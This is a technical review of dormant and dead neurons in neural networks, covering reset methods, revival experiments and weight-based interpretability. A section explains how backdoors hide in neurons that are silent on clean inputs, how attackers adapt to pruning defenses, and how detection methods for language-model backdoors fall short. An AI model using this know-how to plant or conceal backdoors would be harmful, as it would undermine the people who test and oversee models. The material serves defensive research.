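*Dissecting Language Models* (2024), which removes selected skills from language models, deletes an MLP neuron by setting its input weights, bias and output weights to zero. Deleting a dead neuron can change the model's output only on data outside the probe dataset. Deletion is also more permanent than death, because a deleted neuron outputs zero on every input and none of its parameters get a gradient.

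Average loss on similar text is a poor test, because the deleted neurons would hardly ever have fired. In the earlier Good–Turing example, about one new token in 40,000 would activate a neuron that was dead on the sample. Even if deletion raised the loss on each of these tokens by 1, a large increase, the average loss would rise by only 0.000025. A better test would compare the loss only on tokens where a deleted neuron would have fired and on the tokens that follow them.

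Nobody seems to have published such a test for the dead neurons of a pretrained language model. Wild and Anderson held silent neurons at zero for most of training without losing accuracy, but this result doesn't show what would happen on other kinds of text.

Experiments on language-specific neurons suggest that a neuron's activity is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. *CRANE* (2026) switched off neurons in Llama-2-7B that its method had linked to a particular language, and performance in that language clearly dropped. Switching off neurons chosen by their activations had weak or inconsistent effects. However, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* that language models collapse without a tiny set of neurons that are highly active across many tasks.

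Removing other parts of a model can also change which neurons are silent. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) studied pruning, which deletes a share of a model's weights, in multilingual models. Neurons that had rarely fired outside one or two languages often fired more frequently after pruning, and new language-specific neurons appeared. Pruning a model may therefore make a list of its dead neurons out of date.

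The clearest removal experiment comes from reinforcement learning, where Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each possible action, to play Atari games. Whenever they found a dormant neuron, they deleted it and continued training. These agents scored as well as agents that kept their dormant neurons. The same was true of simulated robots trained with another algorithm, SAC.

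This is a stronger test than deleting neurons from a finished network, because an agent's data and learning targets keep changing as it improves. The deleted neurons evidently would not have affected the score later in training, as the residue reading predicts. But each agent stayed on the same game or robot, so the neurons might still have been useful for a new task.

### How ReDo resets a neuron

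Sokar and colleagues also proposed ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". In their Atari experiments, it repeats these steps every 1,000 gradient updates:

1. Compute the dormancy score of every neuron on a batch of 64 inputs.
2. For each neuron with a score of at most τ, draw new input weights from the distribution used at initialization.
3. Set that neuron's output weights to zero.

Setting the new neuron's output weights to zero prevents it from disturbing the network before it has learned anything. When Sokar and colleagues used random output weights instead, their agents scored lower.

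The dead neuron from the first worked example, with input weights (1, 2), bias −5 and output weight 3, shows how a reset restores learning. Suppose the reset gives it input weights (0.5, 0.5), bias 0 and output weight 0. Its activations on the four data points are then 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The network's output is still zero everywhere and the loss is still 11, but the gradient on the output weight is −8.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.05 raises that weight to 0.425 and cuts the loss to 7.7. The input weights get no gradient in the first step, because the output weight is zero, but they do from the next step on.

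If the reset changed only the input weights and kept the old bias of −5, the neuron would stay dead on all four points. The published ReDo algorithm mentions only the weights, while *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) describes resets that include the bias.

### What ReDo did for game-playing agents

Most of the ReDo experiments vary the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step in the game, which is 0.25 by default in DQN. At higher ratios, ordinary agents accumulated more dormant neurons and their scores collapsed. Agents trained with ReDo avoided the collapse and benefited from the extra updates. The DQN results cover 17 games with five runs each.

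Sokar and colleagues then held the number of updates fixed. ReDo agents with a replay ratio of 1 trained on 2.5 million frames and scored almost as well as agents with a ratio of 0.25, which trained on 10 million. Making the network four times as wide helped ordinary agents only slightly, and they still scored far below normal-width agents with ReDo.

Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse. A threshold of τ = 0.1 worked better than 0 or 0.025, so part of the benefit came from resetting neurons that were weakly active but not dead.

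ReDo did not improve performance on simulated robot tasks when the networks were their normal size. Sokar and colleagues suggest that these networks had more capacity than the tasks required, and they report some gains in smaller ones. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the average return rose from 3,964 to 4,472 at half width and from 2,016 to 2,115 at quarter width. Both gains are smaller than the reported uncertainties, which reach 953 and 212, so they are weak evidence that ReDo helps.

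ReDo's resets erase the old weights, so we can't infer from its success whether those weights were useful. In the Atari agents, deleting the dormant neurons did no harm and replacing them helped. The simplest explanation is that the old weights were leftovers with no use, and that the dormant neurons took up space where new neurons could learn something useful.

### Continual backpropagation

ReDo resets every neuron below a threshold. Continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, presented in *Nature*, instead replaces the least useful neurons at a slow, steady rate. It tracks a utility for each neuron and updates it at every step:

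new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |a| × (sum of the absolute output weights).

A neuron therefore has high utility only if it is active and has sizable output weights. From time to time, the algorithm gives the neuron with the lowest utility new random input weights and sets its output weights to zero. This also sets its utility to zero, so the algorithm protects each new neuron from replacement for a fixed number of updates, such as 1,000. In one experiment, the replacement rate was 0.00001 per neuron per update, or about one replacement every 200 updates in a layer of 512 neurons.

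Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on long sequences of tasks. In Continual ImageNet, a network learns to separate two classes of images, then two others, and so on. Ordinary networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

In one test, a residual network learned 100 image classes, five more at a time. By the end, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap, and almost no neurons were active less than 1% of the time.

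The paper's results are less clear-cut than its abstract, which states that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. In Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation performed best, but L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) kept improving performance over at least 5,000 tasks without any resets.

A short memory also makes the utility unreliable for rare features. If the network processes one input per step, a neuron's utility shrinks by a factor of more than 20,000 over 1,000 steps in which it doesn't fire. A neuron that fires strongly on one input in several thousand would look almost dead most of the time, and the algorithm could erase it.

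### Later methods and their results in transformers

Farias and Jozefiak address this problem by comparing each neuron with its own history. Their method, self-normalized resets (SNR), records the gaps between a neuron's activations and resets the neuron when its current gap is improbably long. With a threshold of 1%, a neuron that normally fires on half of all inputs would be reset after about 7 consecutive inputs without firing, and one that normally fires on 0.1% of inputs would be reset after about 4,600.

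The experiments compared several methods on convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a one-layer language model with 256 ReLU neurons. The language model was trained on text from *The Tempest* 500 times, each time with the vocabulary in a new random order. The image models were trained on a version of Continual ImageNet. The table gives results for the last 50 tasks. The two accuracy columns may not be comparable.

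| Method | Convolutional network, accuracy | Vision transformer, accuracy | Language model, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 64% | 3.01 |
| ReDo | 80% | 64% | 2.81 |
| Continual backpropagation | 82% | 70% | 2.94 |
| SNR | 85% | 66% | 3.02 |
| L2 regularization | 80% | 81% | 0.31 |
| SNR and L2 | Not reported | 87% | 0.26 |
| SNR, and L2 on attention only | Not reported | 93% | 0.09 |

Resets alone helped the convolutional network a lot but the transformers much less. Farias and Jozefiak point out that resets don't change the attention layers, which also deteriorated. Penalizing only the attention weights, without any resets, reduced the language model's loss to 0.11. Dead neurons were therefore at most a secondary problem in this model.

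In a larger version with 1,024 neurons and more text, 32.9% of neurons were inactive at an average training step with L2 regularization, compared with 0.06% in the small version. Adding SNR reduced the inactive share to almost zero and lowered the average loss over all tasks from 0.377 to 0.324. Resets did not improve text prediction in Cetin and colleagues' much larger models, which were trained on ordinary text with a penalty on activity. Spare neurons may help more when the task keeps changing.

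*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also locates much of the problem in attention. It tested small language models that had lost the ability to form new circuits. Resetting the attention weights that determine which tokens a head attends to restored this ability in all six runs, while resetting MLP weights had little effect.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GELU models of up to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the neurons in one layer became dormant at τ = 0.01. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, the share of dormant neurons did not increase after the fifth cycle. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list resets as a possible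 remedy but did not test any.

The 95% figure may overstate how many neurons are inactive, because the score compares each neuron with its layer's average. If 95% of neurons are below 1% of that average, the remaining 5% must average about 20 times the layer's average. A few very large activations can therefore make many neurons look dormant even though they still affect the network's output.

Some methods change which neurons are reset, or how strongly. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses tanh neurons, which stop learning when their output is close to 1 or −1. It replaces |a| in the utility with 1 − a², so it can reset the neurons with outputs largest in magnitude. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that dormancy depends on the chosen inputs, and proposes a more precise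 way to select neurons. In *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) add noise to the weights instead of replacing neurons. Less useful neurons get more noise, so some of the old weights can survive.

Resets may also help before fine-tuning. In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, Coetzer and Schreuder (2026) reinitialized selected weights in pretrained image models and reported faster learning and higher accuracy on new tasks. However, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large agents with sparse connections kept learning without resets, while fully connected ones relied on them.

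### Reviving a neuron with its old weights

The only way to show whether an inactive neuron's weights are useful is to revive it without changing them. A neuron can revive this way if training changes earlier layers, the network receives a different kind of data, or someone replaces the activation function.

In this example, a neuron in a later layer has input weights (1, 2), bias −4.1 and output vector (3, −1). It is dead on all four data points. Training then raises a bias in an earlier layer, which adds 0.1 to the second entry of every input the neuron receives.

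| Input before | z before | Input after | z after | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4.1 | (0, 0.1) | −3.9 | Nothing |
| (1, 0) | −3.1 | (1, 0.1) | −2.9 | Nothing |
| (1, 1) | −1.1 | (1, 1.1) | −0.9 | Nothing |
| (2, 1) | −0.1 | (2, 1.1) | 0.1 | (0.3, −0.1) |

The neuron's weights have not changed, but it now adds its old output vector v to the residual stream for one input. For a small activation a, this changes the loss by about a(v · δ), where δ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If δ is (−1, −0.5), v · δ is −2.5 and the loss falls by 0.25. If δ is (0.5, 1), v · δ is 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.05.

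Further training tends to switch harmful revived neurons off again and keep helpful ones active. In the harmful case, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 lowers the neuron's pre-activation z from 0.1 to about −0.06, which switches it off. In the helpful case, the step raises z. If the old output vectors no longer encode anything useful, they should be about as likely to hurt as to help at first, and many revived neurons should soon die again. But survival alone doesn't prove that a neuron's old weights were useful, because an active neuron also starts to learn new ones.

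New inputs can activate a dead neuron without any training if they lie further in the direction of its input weights. Changing the activation function affects all dead neurons at once. If a neuron's pre-activation z is −1, replacing ReLU with SiLU changes its output from 0 to −0.27, so the layer's output now includes −0.27 times the neuron's output vector. If this happened to all 25,800 dead neurons in a layer of OPT-66B, and their output vectors were unrelated and equally long, the sum of their contributions would be about 43 times as long as a single output vector. With a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01, it would be only 1.6 times as long.

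A leaky slope may not be enough to make dead neurons active. When Sokar and colleagues trained agents with leaky ReLU, the share of dormant neurons was only slightly lower than with standard ReLU.

### Evidence from fine-tuning and further training

Voita and colleagues found dead neurons in OPT, but no published study appears to have tracked those neurons through fine-tuning, continued pretraining or reinforcement learning. The available evidence concerns weakly active neurons, average activity or other kinds of networks.

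Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, come closest to a test that keeps the old weights. They studied OLMo, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. As pretraining went on, activity in the MLP layers became concentrated in fewer neurons, and the models became worse at learning new facts.

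To test whether the narrower activity caused this, Kim and colleagues took the final checkpoint and rescaled the least active half of the neurons. They multiplied each neuron's input weights by

q × (average activation in the layer) ÷ (the neuron's own average activation).

With q = 1, a neuron whose activity is a tenth of the layer's average has its weights multiplied by ten. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on medical abstracts mixed with paragraphs of fictional facts, and tested how well it learned those facts. With q at 1 or above, the models generally learned more and forgot less than the unmodified model. With q = 0.5, they did worse on both. Kim and colleagues describe this setting as weakening the inactive neurons further, but their formula still amplifies any neuron below half the layer's average.

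Even the improved models did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining with similarly broad activity. The experiment doesn't show that the old weights contained anything useful, because the gradient on a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, so an amplified neuron learns faster whatever its weights contain. Replacing the same neurons' weights with random ones of equal length would have tested whether the old weights mattered. The method also can't revive a strictly dead neuron, because the formula would divide by zero.

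Studies of fine-tuning report different effects on neuron activity. *MoEfication* (2021) found that fine-tuning raised the average share of active neurons in most of the language models it tested, but this could be because live neurons fired more often. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports the opposite trend in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, where dormant neurons accumulated during further training unless the method periodically reset the model. The paper counts a neuron as dormant if its activation varies little between tokens, so a neuron with a constant output would count as dormant.

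Neurons can change roles over a long training run. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracked which neurons matter inside the experts of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The median correlation was 0.94 between neighboring checkpoints but 0.34 between the first and last. Instruction tuning seems to change neurons less. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) decoded the most likely token from the weights of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 75.4% of neurons gave the same token before and after tuning. Neither study reports how many neurons went from dead to active.

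Fine-tuning may not require reviving inactive neurons. Ji and colleagues updated only the small set of highly active neurons and report gains comparable to or better than those from updating the whole model. In Sokar and colleagues' experiments, a trained agent with many dormant neurons was worse at learning to imitate a stronger agent than a randomly initialized network. Its dormant neurons did not revive, and their number kept growing. The trained agent's other weights also differed from random ones, so dormancy may not have caused its worse performance.

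### An experiment that could decide

OPT-6.7B would suit a direct test because it uses ReLU and has thousands of dead neurons in its first layer. Researchers would first identify which neurons are dead on a large, varied sample. They would then fine-tune four versions of the model, each with several random seeds, on material far from its training data, such as a language it has hardly seen.

| Version | Treatment of the dead neurons before fine-tuning |
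|---|---|
| Kept | No change |
| Deleted | All parameters set to zero |
| Shuffled | Output vectors exchanged at random among the dead neurons of each layer |
| Reset | New input weights, with biases and output weights at zero |

Shuffling doesn't initially change which inputs activate each neuron, but it breaks the link between those inputs and the neuron's output. If the kept version learns faster than the shuffled one, the original pairings of inputs and outputs were useful. If the two perform alike but both beat the deleted version, the neurons are useful only as capacity for new learning. If only the reset version beats the deleted one, the neurons are useful but their old weights hinder learning. Equal results for all four would mean that the model didn't need the extra neurons for this task.

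Researchers would also have to record which dead neurons fire, and when. If none revive, the kept, shuffled and deleted versions will behave identically, and researchers won't learn whether the old weights are useful. If some revive, researchers could test whether they help by deleting them at the end and measuring how the loss changes on tokens that activate them.

A related design starts with neurons known to have had a function. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looked for traces of a forgotten language in speech models by retraining them on it and counting the steps needed to reach a set accuracy. The same approach could work with a ReLU language model trained on one language and then another. Some neurons that were active on the first language may be silent after training on the second. If the model relearns the first language faster with these neurons intact than with their output vectors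 shuffled, their weights still hold something useful.

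## Backdoors stored in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a network during training. The network works normally on clean inputs, which are those without a particular pattern called the trigger, but gives an output the attacker chose when the trigger is present. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. In some backdoored networks, certain neurons are nearly inactive on clean inputs but control the output when the trigger appears.

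The dead neuron from the first worked example, with input weights (1, 2) and bias −5, shows how this is possible. Suppose it also has a third input, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 8.

| First two inputs | z without trigger | z with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | −4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 7 |

Without the trigger, this neuron is dead on all four points, like the original neuron without the third input. Counting activations on clean data can't distinguish them. Neither neuron gets a gradient from further training on clean data, so the trigger weight remains.

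### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits, with a few bright pixels in the corner as the trigger. One version was trained to read any digit with the trigger as the next digit up, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained normally, so testing its accuracy on clean images would not have exposed the backdoor.

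They also backdoored a network that classifies traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note, and it was meant to make the network choose a random wrong class. The backdoored network's accuracy was 86.4% on clean images and 1.3% on triggered ones, compared with 90.0% and 82.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer over clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger didn't change the other neurons' activations. The three groups still responded to the trigger after the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining only its later layers on clean images. This doesn't show whether retraining the whole network would have changed these neurons.

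### Removing the least active neurons

These averages show only that the neurons respond to the trigger. To find out whether the backdoor depends on such neurons, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, removed them. Their defense has three steps:

1. Run clean data through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data falls below a set limit.
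3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

They tested it on three backdoored networks. The first recognized faces and identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. The second recognized spoken digits and answered with the next digit when the recording contained a certain noise. The third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. Attack success is the share of inputs with the trigger that the network classifies as the attacker intended or, for traffic signs, the share of clean accuracy lost when the trigger is present.

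| | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defense | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| Attack success, pruning only | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| Attack success, fine-tuning only | 0% | 44% | 92% |
| Attack success, pruning and fine-tuning | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| Clean accuracy, no defense | 97.8% | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Clean accuracy, pruning and fine-tuning | 97.8% | 98.8% | 87.3% |

Pruning alone cost about 4% of clean accuracy. With fine-tuning, the cost was at most 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy on traffic signs rose.

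Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone gave weak results because the backdoor neurons receive no gradient on clean data. But fine-tuning alone did remove the face backdoor, so either the neurons behind it were slightly active on clean images, or changes elsewhere in the network disabled them.

The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were neurons that only the trigger activated, and removing them sharply reduced attack success. This drop came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. In the speech network, that is at least 174 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

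A ranking by average activation can't separate neurons that all output exactly zero on clean data. If the backdoor neurons had been strictly dead, the ranking should have mixed them with the other silent neurons, unless ties happened to be broken in this order. The clear sequence suggests that at least some backdoor neurons were weakly active on clean inputs, so "nearly silent" may describe them better than "dead".

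An attacker who expects pruning can build a backdoor that doesn't rely on silent neurons, so pruning alone fails. Against this backdoor, the combined defense still reduced attack success to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for traffic signs.

### Testing sensitivity instead of silence

Later defenses use other signs to identify backdoor neurons. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Under these changes, backdoored networks misclassified images more easily than a network without a backdoor. Most of their errors assigned images to the attacker's chosen class, although no image contained the trigger.

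Such changes can activate a silent neuron. The neuron in the first table has a bias of −5, and the input (2, 1) gives it a weighted sum of 4, so it is normally inactive. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40%, the limit in the main experiments, gives 5.6 − 3 = 2.6, so the neuron switches on without the trigger. It also switches on for (1, 1). A dead neuron with no trigger weight would also switch on, but the loss rises only if the neuron's output pushes the network towards a wrong answer. The test therefore measures the effect a neuron would have if it were active, which can't be determined from its average activation.

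To choose which neurons to remove, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They adjust the masks to minimize

α × (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) × (loss on clean images under the worst scaling),

with α = 0.2, and then remove neurons whose mask is below 0.2. Using 500 clean images, they tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with six kinds of attack.

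| Defense | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 65.4% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 4.0% | 1.5 points |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because Fine-Pruning removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer, while the newer method removed them from all layers. A separate test supports the rule itself. Masks chosen without the scaling step also disabled a backdoor after more than 5% of neurons were removed, but clean accuracy fell much more.

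The backdoors in these networks depended on few neurons. Against the attack that Fine-Pruning handled worst, the new method removed 233 of 4,810 neurons. In a four-layer digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43%. Removing 150 from a later layer left it at 4.42% and lowered accuracy to 92.5%. Wu and Wang assume that backdoor neurons are nearly silent on clean data, citing Fine-Pruning, but they don't report how active the removed neurons were.

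### Where backdoors sit in language models

These experiments used small image and speech classifiers, mostly with ReLU neurons. Research on language models since 2025 has instead found that backdoors work largely through components that are also active on clean text.

Pruning based on clean data has worked less well in transformers. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then removed the attention heads that seemed least important on clean reviews. The share of negative reviews misclassified as positive fell from 41.7% to 31.7% at best when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and from 35.4% to 28.1% when it was a writing style. Pruning added little, since fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning gave 33.4% and 28.2%.

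In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The developers planted it during pretraining so that three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues ran the models on fake triggers and replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output under the real trigger. They then measured how much more likely the first word in the new language became.

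Of the ten heads with the largest effects, between three and six were also among the ten that matter most when a text is already in French or German. Choosing heads at random would usually produce no overlap. The trigger therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that handle language on ordinary text.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) qualifies this for the 8-billion-parameter model. Simple classifiers that read the language from the model's internal vectors still identified triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so the trigger's signal occupies different directions in the residual stream from the ordinary language signal. Both findings can be true if the shared heads convert the trigger's signal into French or German near the end of the network.

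Neither study rules out a role for silent neurons. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, where OPT's dead neurons and token detectors are concentrated. An early MLP neuron that detects the Latin phrase would be silent on almost all other text. The head comparison doesn't cover MLP neurons, and it is also unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

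The best evidence on MLP layers comes from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). Their method, DeCNIP, searches for text that works like the trigger and compares average activations with and without it. It then weakens the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose activations change most. Across five models, DeCNIP reduced average attack success from 65% to about 3%, compared with 30% for a general pruning method. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks.

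DeCNIP can't show whether neurons that are silent on clean inputs store backdoors, because it selects only gates with a positive average activation on normal prompts. But weakening a small set of components, many of them already active on clean text, was enough to disable most of the backdoors. In these models, a silent neuron may still detect the trigger, as long as its effect on the output passes through active components.

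Different backdoors with the same goal also change a model in similar ways. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift a trigger causes in each layer's activations. In the middle and later layers, the shifts for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For some pairs of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. This is consistent with the backdoors sharing components, but different neurons could also produce similar shifts by adding similar vectors to the residual stream. Iwahana and colleagues note that similar outputs may also explain part of the similarity.

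No published study appears to have directly tested the MLP neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs in a backdoored language model. Researchers could train a ReLU model with a harmless backdoor, find the neurons that never activate on a large clean sample, and set their activations to zero. Any drop in attack success would show how much the backdoor depends on those neurons.

### Detection today

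Current detection methods for language models mostly search for triggers or signs of an active backdoor, rather than silent neurons. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The method offers no formal guarantee, so a negative result doesn't prove a model is clean.

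*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach, which finds prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor. These prompts can help an investigator decide what kind of input to examine, even if the exact trigger stays unknown.

Components that are active on clean inputs can also hide a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in backdoored models focus strongly on the trigger, but their attention looks normal on clean inputs. A component that responds to the trigger also may not control the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some late-layer features scored highly on a gradient-based measure of importance, but changing them did not control the backdoor.

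Removing an unknown backdoor remains difficult. Iwahana and colleagues found that existing defenses often failed to both suppress backdoors and keep the model useful. They got better results by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and training the model to ignore it, which also weakened the unknown one. Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning are now mainly baselines, for example in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026).

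### Planted triggers and naturally dead neurons

In a backdoored network, a neuron can be inactive, or nearly so, on an entire clean test set and still determine the output on other inputs. A count of dead neurons on clean data therefore doesn't show that those neurons have no effect. Collecting more clean data won't reveal the effect if none of it contains the trigger.

Backdoor neurons learned their function from training examples that activated them. In the speech experiment, 300 of the 3,300 training samples contained the trigger, so neurons that responded to it received gradients regularly. These neurons look dead only because the defender's data contains no such examples. By contrast, a naturally dead neuron that stopped activating early in training and never activated again could not learn from later examples.

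A planted trigger shows that a silent neuron can have a function, but it doesn't show that naturally dead neurons do. *Fine-Pruning* contains some evidence that they don't, since the first neurons that Liu and colleagues removed were silent on triggered inputs too. Those neurons may have responded to inputs in neither dataset, but even in networks with a backdoor, many of the silent neurons did not contribute to it.

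## What dead neurons do to analysis based on weights

Reading a model's weights requires no trigger or test data, so it could reveal functions that clean inputs never activate. But a neuron that never fires still has weights, and most weight-based methods treat those weights like any other neuron's.

### Methods that leave out activity

The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. In vocabulary projection, analysts multiply this matrix by a neuron's output weights to see which tokens the neuron would promote if it fired. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food", which analysts would label a food concept. The survey's main reservation is that the method assumes vectors inside the network use the same directions as the output vocabulary. Dead neurons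 are a separate problem, because the calculation doesn't use the neuron's activation and so produces top tokens even for a neuron that never fires.

Even random output weights produce a list of top tokens. With 50,000 tokens and roughly normal scores, the highest score is about four standard deviations above the average by chance. Related tokens also tend to score high together. If the unembedding vectors of "Food" and "food" have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and one scores 4.1 standard deviations above average, the other should score about 3.7, enough for the top ten. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a function, unless random vectors produce such lists much less often.

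Three other kinds of analysis have the same gap:

- Comparing a neuron's input weights with its output weights shows whether it would strengthen or weaken the direction it detects.
- Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms. Each term measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it along an output direction.
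- Layer statistics, such as the average length of the weight vectors, summarize all neurons at once.

Analysts who use SVD usually start with the largest singular values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how they project the top singular vectors onto the vocabulary. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies SVD to MLP weight matrices instead of training an auxiliary model such as a sparse autoencoder.

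### A dead neuron with the largest singular value

In this example, a layer has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons.

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output weights | Highest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Dead | (0, 3) | −10 | (3, 0) | −7 |

The layer's output is (0, ReLU(x₁)). The second input has no effect, and the first output is always zero.

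Multiplying the output matrix by the input matrix gives a matrix with rows (0, 9) and (1, 0), whose singular values are 9 and 1. The larger one comes entirely from the dead neuron, so that neuron accounts for 81/82, or about 99%, of the sum of squared singular values. The layer never copies its second input to its first output, but an analyst looking only at the weights would conclude that this is mainly what it does.

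The other methods don't correct this mistake. The average length of the dead neuron's input weights is 2, twice that of the live neuron. The cosine similarity between input and output weights is 0 for both neurons, so it doesn't distinguish them.

If the dead neuron's output weights were (0, 3) instead, the product would have rows (0, 0) and (1, 9). Its only non-zero singular value would be about 9.06, for the input direction (1, 9). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.11 with (1, 0), the only direction the layer responds to. Discarding singular directions afterwards can't separate the two neurons, so analysts have to remove dead neurons before the decomposition.

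The product of the matrices leaves out the biases, and in this example the bias keeps the neuron silent. Someone who knew the bias and the input range could prove that the neuron is dead, much as one can with the LayerNorm bound for some neurons in language models.

The example also depends on the dead neuron having large weights, which weight decay makes less likely over time. If decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.00001 at each step, weights shrink to 37% of their original size after 100,000 steps. The neuron's input and output weights both shrink by this factor, so its singular value falls from 9 to about 1.2. If the live neuron's weights stay the same, the dead one keeps the largest singular value for about 110,000 steps.

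### What a dead neuron's weights contain

A neuron that dies during training may have weights that combine random initial values with something it learned earlier. Let w₀ be its initial weights and u the part learned by the time it dies. If only decay acts afterwards, its final weights are

w = D w₀ + D′ u,

where D is the fraction that decay leaves over the whole of training and D′ the fraction it leaves between the neuron's death and the end.

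The table shows this formula's results for three neurons over 100,000 steps, using the decay factor above. Each neuron starts with a weight vector of length 1, and the learned part is perpendicular to the initial weights.

| Step of death | Length of learned part at death | Final length | Cosine with initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 90,000 | 3 | 2.74 | 0.13 |

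The cosine similarity is more informative than the length. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so even a similarity of 0.13 is more than eight standard deviations from the zero expected by chance. The initial weights are therefore still detectable in a neuron that learned for most of training.

Researchers with checkpoints can estimate when a neuron last fired, then compare its weights from shortly after that point, once Adam's leftover updates have faded, with its final weights. If the weight vector's direction is unchanged and its length has shrunk by the amount expected from weight decay, only decay has acted on it since the earlier checkpoint.

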